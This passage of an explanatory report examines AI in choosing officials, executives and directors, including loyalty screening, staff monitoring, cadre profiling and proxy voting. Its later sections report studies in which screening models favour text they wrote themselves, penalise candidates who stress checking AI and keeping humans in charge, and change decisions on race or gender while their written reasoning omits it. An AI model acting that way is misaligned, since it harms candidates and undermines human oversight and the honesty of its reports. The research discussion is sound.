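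White House personnel officials gave the Washington Examiner a similar account, though they denied that anyone had to pledge loyalty. They said they read candidates' published work and posts, then interviewed them about eight times, and sent doubtful cases to the office's director or his deputy. For some positions, the president himself reviewed two or three finalists. The office also drew on lists from outside government, including a database of more than 1,500 young Republicans whom an allied group had vetted. Even without AI, that database could have had a large influence on who got junior positions.

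Neither report mentions AI. Both describe people reading, asking questions and making decisions in the first weeks of the administration, so they don't show what the office does now.

Such an office might want AI because it has too few staff to screen applicants thoroughly. Trump's personnel office had about 30 staff in his first term, too few to read ten years of posts by every applicant. A language model could do so cheaply. A shortage of staff time has probably limited loyalty screening for as long as governments have tried it. Harris found that the Soviet secretariat of the 1920s was too overwhelmed to select for loyalty even if it had wanted to. This is only grounds for suspicion, and doesn't show that the White House has used AI in this way.

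Software might also apply the office's standards differently from the people who set them. Officials said past work for Trump's 2024 opponents automatically disqualified a candidate. Yet Tricia McLaughlin, who had been communications director for Vivek Ramaswamy, one of those opponents, became an assistant secretary of homeland security. People can make an exception for someone they know and trust. A program that strictly enforced the rule would have removed her from the list, and officials could have restored her only if someone noticed she was missing.

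### Reported monitoring of federal staff

The most direct claim that AI has tested the loyalty of US officials concerns people already in government. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two unnamed people who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor staff for language hostile to Trump or Musk, including in Microsoft Teams. A third unnamed source said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language."

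All three sources were passing on what appointees had said, and Reuters could not independently confirm that the AI was in use. The appointees may have known about a real system, misunderstood a plan, or exaggerated one to keep staff quiet. The EPA later said that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it in the personnel decisions it made with DOGE. It did not say whether anyone was using AI to monitor staff. Some later articles presented the claim with more certainty than Reuters had. Ivanova (2025), in *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, wrote that according to Reuters the technology was already in use at the agency.

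A president can choose political appointees partly for their views, but an employment lawyer told Ivanova that discriminating against civil servants for partisan reasons is a prohibited personnel practice. If managers acted on an AI tool's output, an employee might find it hard to prove, because the managers could give a different official reason for a dismissal or transfer.

Such a tool would also make mistakes. An enforcement lawyer at the EPA might quote an angry letter from the public, or warn a colleague that a new policy would lose in court. Software that searches for hostile language could flag both messages, although neither shows that the lawyer is disloyal.

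The unconfirmed rumour about the software could have changed who stays in government even if no tool existed, because staff would respond to what they believed. According to one source, a manager told staff to "be careful what you say, what you type and what you do". Some people will respond by keeping quiet, and those with the best prospects elsewhere may leave.

### Campaign workers and party candidates

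Companies sell AI to vet people who work on election campaigns. In 2024 the US firm Ferretly launched a product that searches for a person's social media profiles and flags content such as hate speech, drug use, nudity and ties to extremist groups, according to Government Technology. The client decides what to do about each flag. Ferretly advertises that its platform can analyse up to ten years of public posts. These descriptions come largely from the company and do not show how many campaigns use the product or how accurate it is.

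The software finds accounts partly by comparing faces and by approximate matching, which can link a profile to someone even if the details do not match exactly. A person with a common name might therefore be flagged for a stranger's post. Clients can also add their own keywords, so a campaign could search for threats of violence or, just as easily, for criticism of its candidate or support for a rival faction.

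The product covers canvassers and poll watchers, who have little power. But new presidents often reward campaign aides with government jobs, so screening at the campaign stage can affect who is available for later appointments. A 22-year-old rejected by a campaign because of a social media post from their teens may never build the contacts that lead to a political career.

Parties could use the same software to check people who want to stand for office. They already have reason to search candidates' old posts, since opponents and journalists will do so. It is unclear whether any party relies on AI for this.

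A program that came to light in November 2026 shows how easily a party office could build its own tool. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, wrote it largely with Anthropic's Claude. Over about six weeks, the program went through 114,647 posts, mostly from House members and journalists. Among other things, it tracked factions in the party and logged which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks. His office said he did not know about the program and never used its material.

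Nothing suggests that the program affected anyone's career. Still, Democrats had just nominated Jeffries for speaker, and House leaders have much influence over who gets committee posts. A record of who had defended the leader would be useful to anyone assigning them. The public learned of the program because its code was in an open online repository. A more careful office could run a similar program without outsiders knowing.

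### Digital profiles of Chinese officials

The Chinese Communist Party manages the careers of a vast number of officials, or cadres, and political reliability is one of its explicit criteria for judging them. Chinese companies and researchers have proposed using AI to build a digital profile of each official to help decide promotions. There is much less evidence about what party organisations do with such profiles.

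Sixth Tone's *'Smart Red Cloud' Tracks Party Cadres' Ideological Correctness* (2017) describes the most concrete example, a platform that a start-up was developing with the party school of Sichuan province. One function, "Portrait of Cadres", was meant to predict officials' future ideas and behaviour from evaluations of their past performance. Its inputs included attendance at party activities, education, online comments, marital status and home ownership. The company's marketing head, Liang Lihua, said it would supplement the usual method, in which leaders study candidates' résumés and discuss them as a group.

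More than 50 party organisations had adopted the platform by then. It also included an app with policy news and a calendar of training events, so an organisation could adopt it without scoring anyone for promotion. Most of the details came from the company that was selling it, and they do not show whether a score ever changed a promotion or whether the scoring function still exists.

The inputs would affect which kinds of officials do well. Attendance at party activities is easy to count, and an ambitious official can attend more of them, but it is harder to record whether someone told a superior that a project was failing. A score built from data like attendance could favour visible conformity even if the party leaders who bought the system wanted competent administrators.

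More recent Chinese writing is mostly about what AI could do. In *Research and Application on the Model of State-Owned Enterprise Cadre Portrait*, Liu, Shen and Xue propose a model that profiles managers in state-owned companies using language processing and personnel data, partly to help select them. In *数字技术赋能下的干部人才智能选育与优化策略*, a journal article on selecting and training officials with digital technology, Lin (2026) proposes combining work results, appraisals and daily behaviour into profiles, which an algorithm would match to the needs of each post. Lin wants humans to lead in judging values and officials to be able to appeal, but names no organisation that works this way.

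Lin also suggests adjusting the model according to how well the officials it helped to select perform, which would run into the selective labels problem too. In *新一代人工智能技术与公共人力资源管理*, a review of research on AI in managing public employees, Chen and Zhang (2026) list bias and unclear responsibility among the risks. So Chinese scholars are discussing some of the same problems as Western scholars, but these publications are not evidence that AI already decides which officials are promoted. Better evidence would be a party organisation's own rules for using the scores, or a comparison of officials' scores with their later promotions.

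## How is AI used to choose executives and board directors?

Companies choose their leaders more privately than governments do and rarely name the people they reject, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much AI affects the choice of a chief executive. There is better evidence about boards. Researchers have tested whether an algorithm could pick better directors than companies do, and in 2026 one of the largest US investors began using AI to help it vote on directors.

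### How an executive search runs

A board that wants to look outside the company for a chief executive usually hires a search firm. The firm's consultants first agree with the board on what the job requires. They then map the market by working out which companies are likely to employ suitable people and who holds the relevant jobs there. From this they draw up a longlist. They call the people on it, many of whom aren't looking for a new job, interview those who are interested and write a report on each. The board meets a handful of them, often alongside candidates from inside the company, and makes its choice.

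Search firms and software companies advertise AI for most of the desk work: mapping the market, building the longlist, summarising careers and scoring people against the brief. This advertising is weak evidence of what happens in a search for a chief executive. A firm might use a tool every day to find regional sales managers but hardly at all for top jobs, or use it for top jobs without changing whom the board meets. Search firms also have mixed motives when they describe their methods. They want to look modern, but they charge large fees for their consultants' judgement and contacts, so they may not want clients to know how much of the work software did.

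Software probably has the most influence when it maps the market for possible candidates, because candidates for top jobs mostly don't apply. Unlike a rejected applicant, someone the software misses may never learn that there was a search. Suppose the board wants a person who has run a large division, and the software searches job titles for "president" or "divisional chief executive". It would miss a woman who ran an equally large business as "general manager, Nordics". If a consultant asks a chatbot for names, the answer depends partly on whom the model's training text mentions.

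The same software could widen a search, because it can review far more careers than any consultant can remember. But if the board asks for someone like the last chief executive, the software may just find more people like him.

### The argument that connections still decide

AI screening may matter little if people at the top mostly choose people they know. Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, cite a long line of work on company boards suggesting that they do. In 1932 Berle and Means wrote that a company's management could "virtually dictate their own successors", because it appointed the committee that controlled the shareholders' votes. More recent research found that complex companies are more likely to appoint directors with ties to the chief executive or the existing board. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that the chief executive can usually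 veto a new director.

When a board already has someone in mind, the longlist of candidates is a formality, and it hardly matters whether a person or a program wrote it. But some boards search more widely. Glenn Kelman, then chief executive of the property company Redfin, wrote in 2016 that the company had stopped relying exclusively on its directors' connections and had sought candidates from many sources. A board that does this knows less about the candidates, so it has to rely more on the person or program that compiled and summarised the list. AI may therefore have the most influence at companies that try hardest to look beyond the people their directors already know.

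### Testing an algorithm that picks directors

Erel and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could predict which new directors would do well, using only what a company's nominating committee could have known at the time. They collected data on 41,015 appointments of independent directors to the boards of 4,887 listed US companies between 2000 and 2014, and had usable voting results for 24,054 of those appointments.

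One director's performance is hard to measure because boards act as a group and mostly in private, so the researchers used shareholders' votes. They took each new director's average share of the vote over the first three years and subtracted the average for all the directors standing at that company. A director who got 93% when the average was 96% would score minus three percentage points. Subtracting the average avoids penalising someone merely for joining an unpopular board.

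The researchers trained several machine-learning models on appointments from 2000 to 2011 and tested them on those from 2012 to 2014. The two best models were XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and Lasso, a linear model that drops variables that add little. A conventional regression using variables from earlier research had no predictive power.

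The new directors in the lowest 1% of XGBoost's predictions later scored 3.1 points below their colleagues on average, while those in the top 1% scored 1.2 points above. The predictions were mainly useful at the extremes, since even directors at the tenth percentile of predictions had actual scores close to the average for all new directors.

The differences were larger when the researchers trained the model to predict strong opposition or early departures instead. Of the tenth of directors it rated most likely to face strong opposition, 23% got less than 90% of the vote, compared with 1.3% of the tenth it rated least likely. Of the tenth it rated most likely to leave early, 43% left within two years, compared with under 2% of the tenth it rated least likely.

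### What would have happened with other candidates?

These results alone don't show that companies chose badly, since the alternatives might have been worse. This is the selective labels problem. To reduce it, the researchers listed people who had joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles at about the same time as each appointment in the test years, an average of 147 per appointment. These people were evidently available and willing to travel to the area, and most would probably have preferred the larger company. The researchers then used the votes each person received at the smaller company as a stand-in for the votes they would have received at the larger one.

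Directors who the algorithm predicted would do worst performed worse than the alternatives. They typically ranked at the 23rd percentile of their comparison group, while directors with the best predictions ranked at the 80th percentile of theirs. However, the researchers compared the first group with the candidates the algorithm rated highest and the second with those it rated lowest, which widens the gap. When they compared both groups with all the candidates, they still found a statistically significant difference in the same direction.

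The method assumes that votes at one company are a fair guide to votes at another. If shareholders of small companies were more lenient, for example, the alternative candidates would look better than they were. The researchers argue that a constant error would matter little because it would affect directors with good and bad predictions alike, and that the error would have to vary with the predictions to produce their result.

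A more serious limit, for anyone interested in who gets power, is that everyone in the comparison group had just joined another company's board, so that company had already judged them suitable. The study can show that a company might have done better with one of these directors, but it can't show how executives whom no board has ever appointed would perform as directors, and they are the people a wider search is supposed to find.

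### Whom the algorithm preferred

The researchers compared the companies' predictable mistakes, meaning directors whom XGBoost placed in the bottom tenth and who ended up there, with the candidates XGBoost rated highest for the same seats.

| | Predictable mistakes | Algorithm's preferred candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% | 83% |
| Current board seats | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Listed boards ever served on | 6.4 | 2.6 |
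| Size of professional network | 1,714 | 1,261 |
| Average age | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| International work experience | 14% | 5% |
| Ivy League education | 15% | 15% |

Erel and colleagues see signs of an "old boys club", in which men who have sat on many boards keep getting invited onto more. The figures support the claim about many boards better than the claim about men, since the algorithm's candidates held about half as many board seats but were still overwhelmingly male. They were also slightly older, and less likely to have worked abroad or in a university. A company that adopted the algorithm to diversify its board might not get more diversity in some of these respects.

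The gap in board seats does not seem to come from how the researchers built the comparison group. People who join smaller companies may have fewer other seats, but the researchers report very similar results under their alternative methods, one of which dropped the restriction on company size.

### Do votes measure performance?

The algorithm predicts what shareholders will approve of, which may differ from what makes a good director. Large investors often have fixed rules about board seats. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), the firm generally withholds its votes in North America from directors who sit on more than four public boards and from chief executives who sit on more than two besides their own. If investors applied similar rules during the study, the algorithm could have learned to predict those rules without learning anything about who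 governs a company well. The rules may be sensible, because a director with six boards has little time for each, but the algorithm would then mostly reproduce a policy that investors already had.

A director's committee role also affects the vote. In the study, sitting on the compensation committee lowered the predicted score by 0.22 points on average, and sitting on the audit committee raised it by 0.16. The most likely reason for the drop is that shareholders who dislike the chief executive's pay vote against the people who approved it. They seem to hold members of other committees responsible in the same way. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) report in *2026 Proxy Season Review* that the heads of nominating and governance committees got 90.9% of the vote on average in 2026, the lowest of any committee heads. They interpret these votes as complaints about the board's make-up and oversight,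 and not necessarily about the individual.

Erel and colleagues reply that, on one view, directors exist to represent shareholders, so their popularity with shareholders is their performance. They also found that share prices fell by 1.94% on average around the announcement of directors predicted to perform worst, and rose by 0.75% for those predicted to perform best. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on voting rules, but it reflects what investors thought in the first few days, before the director had done anything. An earlier draft of the study linked votes to company profits, but one director can't easily be credited with the profits of a whole company.

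Even so, this is the best evidence in the corporate world that AI could improve selection for powerful posts. Companies repeatedly appointed people whose unpopularity they could have foreseen, and an algorithm has no personal ties to influence its choices. These mistakes were more common at companies with strong takeover defences, few independent directors, and many directors who had joined under the current chief executive. This suggests that some boards chose badly because they were protecting management, not just because they misjudged people.

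It also suggests a problem with the remedy, because those boards have the least reason to follow an algorithm's advice. Erel and colleagues expect large investors to push companies into using such tools. But they tested theirs only on past data, so the study can't show whether a board would follow its advice or whether the company would do better as a result. They also warn that an algorithm may miss specialist knowledge or government connections, for instance, and that people would change their behaviour once companies relied on one. For example, a director could give up two board seats to raise her score without becoming any better at the job. The study also covers only independent directors, so its results may not apply to chief executives.

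### How investors vote on directors

Shareholders of a US company usually elect its directors at the annual meeting, mostly by proxy, sending in their votes beforehand. The board nominates the candidates, who rarely face rivals. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that directors of companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market, got just over 95% of the vote on average in the first half of 2026. Only 50 directors got less than half. Rivals contested board seats at just 36 companies, and at 32 of those they sought some of the seats rather than control.

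Director elections seldom remove anyone directly, but they can still affect how directors use their power. Erel and colleagues cite research suggesting that directors with relatively low support are more likely to leave or move to less prominent positions. They also cite a finding that directors are more likely to fire the chief executive when they are soon up for re-election.

Big investors dominate shareholder votes. Individual shareholders vote only about 30% of their shares, while institutions vote roughly 77% (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). An institution may own shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold their meetings within a few months of each other. Many institutions therefore pay firms called proxy advisers to research each meeting and recommend how to vote. Two of these firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market, according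 to Banking Dive.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm was reported to be replacing proxy advisers for US companies with an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ. The platform manages the voting process, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, a company memo described JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisers for US votes.

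J.P. Morgan Asset Management's guidelines make people responsible for its votes. A committee of senior staff approves the voting rules each year, and an employee called the proxy administrator applies them with portfolio managers, analysts and corporate governance specialists. Staff can override a rule if they record their reasons, and different portfolio managers can vote different ways on the same director. Some coverage made the Proxy IQ software sound more independent than it is. For example, Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that JPMorgan would now rely "solely" on it.

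Outside firms still process JPMorgan's voting instructions, and they may decide some votes themselves, such as when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest or holds a company's shares only in certain index-tracking funds. For US companies, however, JPMorgan's own decision-makers now look only at in-house research.

Some of the rules on directors are easy to automate, such as withholding votes from those who miss more than a quarter of meetings without a valid excuse. Others require judgement, such as the rules that staff should generally withhold votes from directors with "a history of poor performance or inadequate risk oversight" and from compensation committee members where pay is out of line with performance. If Proxy IQ gathers the evidence for these judgements and proposes an answer, it could affect the vote even though a person makes the final decision.

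The workload makes this more likely. JPMorgan had 31 stewardship specialists worldwide at the end of 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). More than 3,000 US meetings work out to about 97 per specialist, before counting meetings abroad. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, and many items are routine, but nobody could study every director closely.

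It is too early to say whether the tool changed how JPMorgan votes. Average support for directors was about the same in 2026 as in 2025, and the number who got less than 70% support fell slightly, from 261 to 255, but one investor's votes would barely affect these totals. US funds must disclose their votes every year, so a researcher could compare how JPMorgan's funds voted on directors before and after the change.

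Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. JPMorgan revises its rules every year, so a difference might come from the rules and not the software. According to Banking Dive, it had also planned to remove the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024, so the 2025 votes may already reflect JPMorgan's own views. How often portfolio managers reject Proxy IQ's recommendations would be the most useful figure, but only JPMorgan can count the rejections.

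### Has influence spread beyond the two advisers?

The advisers' power comes from many investors voting the same way. Suppose a director would normally get 95% of the vote. If investors with 25% of the votes all follow an adviser who opposes her, her support could fall to 70%, which would embarrass the board. An investor with 3% of the votes, acting alone, could lower it only to 92%. So when a large investor forms its own view instead of following the advisers, the two firms can move fewer votes together.

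The evidence from 2026 suggests that the advisers have lost some influence but still have plenty. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that the advisers' recommendations had become less decisive as investors relied more on their own analysis. But voting results still differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). That difference somewhat overstates ISS's influence, because a director who misses half the meetings would lose votes anyway. Even in voting data from 2003 to 2017, cited by Erel and colleagues, when ISS and management disagreed, index funds sided with management 54% of the time and active funds 42% of the time.

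Other changes are moving votes away from the advisers. Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing its own policy guidelines from 2027. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million investors in its funds have chosen a policy for casting their share of the votes, including in director elections.

Within JPMorgan, though, Proxy IQ could make voting more uniform. Its portfolio managers are free to disagree with one another, but they now get their recommendations on US companies from one system and have no outside research to compare them with. Errors may also be harder to notice, because only JPMorgan's staff see its internal research, whereas many investors read an adviser's report on a director and any of them might spot a mistake. Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to build their own AI tools. That would spread influence more widely if the tools reached different conclusions,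 but much less so if they ran on the same underlying models.

Some of the advisers' lost influence may go to boards. In September 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, cleared the way for any listed company to offer small shareholders a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, Hunter reports. Shareholders in Goldman Sachs's version can still change individual votes or leave the programme. Companies made little use of such programmes in the 2026 season, and the programmes don't require AI. But individuals own roughly 30% of Goldman's shares, and if many individual shareholders signed up at a company with similar ownership, its board would gain a block of automatic votes for its nominees.

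## What kinds of people do screening models prefer?

AI screening could change who holds power if models favour some people over others who are equally qualified. Researchers usually check for this with paired tests, in which a model scores two files that differ in only one trait, such as the person's name. Nearly all of these tests use ordinary résumés. They give good evidence that many models favour text they wrote themselves, and some evidence that models give lower scores to people who are cautious about AI and higher scores to people with prestigious backgrounds. The results on race and gender conflict. Political affiliation probably matters most for how people use power, but hardly anyone has tested it in a screening task.

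### Where a preference comes from

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is the best-known case of a statistical model that copied a preference from past decisions. According to *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), the tool learned from past hiring in technical jobs dominated by men, and it penalised résumés that included the word "women".

A language model picks up associations from its general training text, such as which kinds of people writers tend to call leaders. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and feedback. This stage, called post-training, can remove some preferences and add others.

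*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two career profiles and asked whom to call back, changing the name and graduation year on one profile to signal a different race, gender or age. Post-training shifted the results against older candidates (aged 45 to 58, compared with 22 to 35) by 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The shifts on race and gender were less consistent and came largely from one or two models.

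In one model family with public intermediate versions, the age preference appeared when the developer trained the model on example answers. That step also improved the model's ability to match people's skills to the job more than any other, so a developer can't skip it without losing that improvement.

It is unclear what this means for senior posts. If everyone on a longlist is over 45, a penalty for being over 45 doesn't affect who is chosen. The penalty could matter when a 40-year-old competes with a 57-year-old, but the study included no one between 35 and 45 or over 58.

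The user's instructions also affect the ranking. If an official asks for a "dynamic" leader, the model could treat a recent graduation date as a sign of dynamism, even though the official may not mean a young one. A developer or user could also plant a preference deliberately.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. It could affect many selections, because candidates now often write their applications with the same few models that employers use for screening.

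In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, including chief financial officer and sales director, with 50 candidates for each job. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they were given only the letters, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lost 0.53. When they were also given the candidate's CV, the biggest average gain fell to 0.12. The models' preference for their own letters was also modest. With the CV included, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

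Differences this small can still change who is shortlisted. The researchers simulated a shortlist of 25 from 50, in which the stronger candidates all used the least favoured writer and the weaker ones used one of the most favoured. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of writer. But this was the worst pairing of writers they found, and random variation in the scores alone displaced about two people. They traced most of the effect to measurable features of the writing, above all how closely a letter's content matched the job advertisement.

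Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a much larger effect when models compared their own text with human writing. They defined self-preference as a difference between two probabilities:

Self-preference = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Here Y′ = 1 means that the model picks the text. S = 1 means that the model wrote it, and S = 0 that a person or another model did. Y = 1 means that the text is good enough for a human judge to pick it. The formula therefore compares only good texts, and a result of zero means that the model picks its own at the same rate as those written by others.

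The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then asked it to choose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for signs of writing quality, they found a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points in the five larger models. GPT-4o had the highest figure, so it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one nine times. Smaller models had much weaker self-preference or none. Results were mixed when the rival text came from another model, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own.

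Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the evaluator. The evaluator chose four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the evaluator's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. If 60% is a relative difference, they took about 2.5 of the four places on average in that occupation, compared with two under a neutral evaluator.

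Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its self-preference from 82 points to 61. Combining its vote with those of two small models that had little self-preference reduced the figure to 30, although small models may be worse at judging candidates.

Candidates for senior posts often don't write the documents used to judge them. An officer's superior writes her evaluation, and a search consultant writes the report on a possible chief executive. A model with self-preference could then favor candidates whose superior or consultant happened to use it. A long record should weaken this effect, much as the CV did for Pagan and colleagues, but a small advantage could still decide between otherwise close finalists. The Army's AutoCSL does not have this problem because it doesn't write anything.

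### Race and gender

The most recent test found that models favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek and Llama, estimated a salary for each version. Every model's estimates were higher on average for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

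The versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The female ones used words like "understanding" and "people manager", while the male ones used "technical" and "technical lead". When the researchers tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns in four of the models, the masculine wording raised the estimate every time. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when the prompt described the model as a regular recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described it as a senior human-resources expert.

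The effect of wording may be the most relevant result for positions of power, because candidates for them have long files written by other people. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that recommendation letters describe women as warmer and men as more assertive. Even if a ministry deleted every name and pronoun, a model might still favour the men because of how their superiors had described them.

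*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that most newer models favour women and Black candidates or show no clear preference. The researchers gave 14 models pairs of profiles with distinctively Black or white names for 6,006 real entry-level job postings, and asked whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black ones. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. Of the rest, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black one.

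None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. On gender, ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either trait. Gao and colleagues think post-training first overcorrected the bias in the original training text and later moved models closer to neutral. This explanation fits the results, but they compared finished models and did not test the training itself.

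A model that looks neutral in a simple test may be biased in real use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) confirmed that telling models not to discriminate nearly eliminated race and gender gaps when the prompt was simple. But when the prompt also included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, location and culture, the same instructions left gaps in interview rates of as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

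Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This is worrying for senior posts, which are nearly always more selective than that. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

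These studies therefore disagree partly because their models differ in age and partly because their tasks differ. Keita and colleagues asked models to suggest salaries and included gendered wording, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no and changed only names. A model might invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. Science News Explores' earlier article *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* adds to the disagreement by describing tools that favoured white- or male-sounding names.

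Removing names does not guarantee similar selection rates across groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with personal details deleted. It calculated impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. With GPT-4o, 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates scored above the cut-off, a ratio of 0.77. The lowest racial ratio for any general language model was 0.64, compared with 0.96 for a model trained on hiring data.

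The researchers work for Eightfold, which makes the specialised model, so they had an interest in this result. These candidates also differed in more than race, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model treated equally qualified people differently. The same caution applies to the Stanford research on hiring algorithms in real use reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

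None of these tests shows what kinds of candidates a model would favor when choosing a general or a central banker. A researcher can change the name on an unknown accountant's résumé, but a well-known candidate's record identifies her even without a name, and the model's training text may have included information about her.

### Political views and affiliation

There is very little direct evidence on political affiliation. Xu and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues that varied political affiliation on résumés, and Karvonen and Marks list it among studies that found bias of this kind. But the experiment covered ordinary jobs and used models that are now several generations old.

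Most other research asks models for political opinions or votes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real parliamentary records. The models leaned left or towards the centre and were clearly biased against right-wing conservative parties. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked ten models to choose between a Democratic and a Republican candidate. Nine chose the Democrat by a large margin, while Gemini Pro 1.5 always chose the Republican. Nine also preferred Labour to the Conservatives in a British version.

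Research on the political leanings of language models does not show that a screening model will reject conservatives. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that this research relies on abstract tests designed for people, not on practical tasks. A model that picks Labour when forced to choose a party might still ignore a candidate's party when scoring their budget experience.

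Models also differ in their politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models vote on 1,221 measures from the US Congress, and their positions covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. Switching to another supplier's model could therefore reverse any political preference in the screening. The title of *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that a model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. If this also happens in screening, a model might favour candidates who share the politics it infers from a personnel office's instructions.

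A model can react to a person's party even when the text doesn't state it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined the internal activity of a small Llama model as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A single direction in that activity was enough to tell a Republican tweet from a Democratic one about 94% of the time when given one of each. Politicians' tweets are unusually partisan, though, and a career diplomat's evaluations would give much weaker clues about party. The paper showed that the model represents party and that this affects what it writes, but did not test whether it affects how it scores candidates.

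A more useful experiment would take real files for senior posts and change one line in each, such as which party's administration the person had worked for. It would have to use several models and several versions of the instructions. Even then, a difference in the models' assessments would be hard to interpret for political appointments, because an administration may legitimately want people who share its views. It would be much clearer evidence of a problem for posts in a regulator or a military command, which are supposed to be nonpartisan.

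### Candidates who are cautious about AI

There is better evidence that models prefer candidates who are comfortable with AI. Mao, Guo and colleagues rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés in four ways for *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026). One version expressed trust in AI, one described using it without giving an opinion, one didn't mention it, and one stressed checking its output and keeping humans in charge. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then chose between versions of the same résumé.

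All seven models preferred each of the other versions to the cautious one. When the cautious version competed with the trusting one, its loss rate exceeded its win rate by 42 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, which picked the trusting version about nine times out of ten. However, the version that expressed open trust in AI didn't reliably beat the one that described neutral use of it, and Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral version.

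These choices were between otherwise identical people. When Mao and colleagues compared candidates with different qualifications, those differences limited the effect. That is reassuring for ordinary hiring, but less so for a final shortlist where everyone is highly qualified.

This preference could affect policy fairly directly, because senior officials decide how much authority to give to AI. The researchers tried to show this by simulating company boards. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards, and both kinds of board approved 97.5% of sound ones. But the board members were copies of GPT-4o instructed to hold those attitudes. The simulation therefore shows how GPT-4o acts out these attitudes, and real directors who hold them may vote quite differently.

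Instructing GPT-4o to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism about AI did not solve the problem. The model began to prefer neutral candidates to trusting ones, and its preference for résumés that didn't mention AI over cautious ones grew from 13 points to 82. Perhaps it treated an emphasis on human oversight as an irrelevant opinion, although such oversight is part of the job in many senior posts.

### Prestige and whose names come up

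An official who asks a chatbot to suggest people for a post could use its answer as the longlist. Research on such suggestions, including two audits titled *Whose name comes up?*, mostly covers scholars, not commanders or executives.

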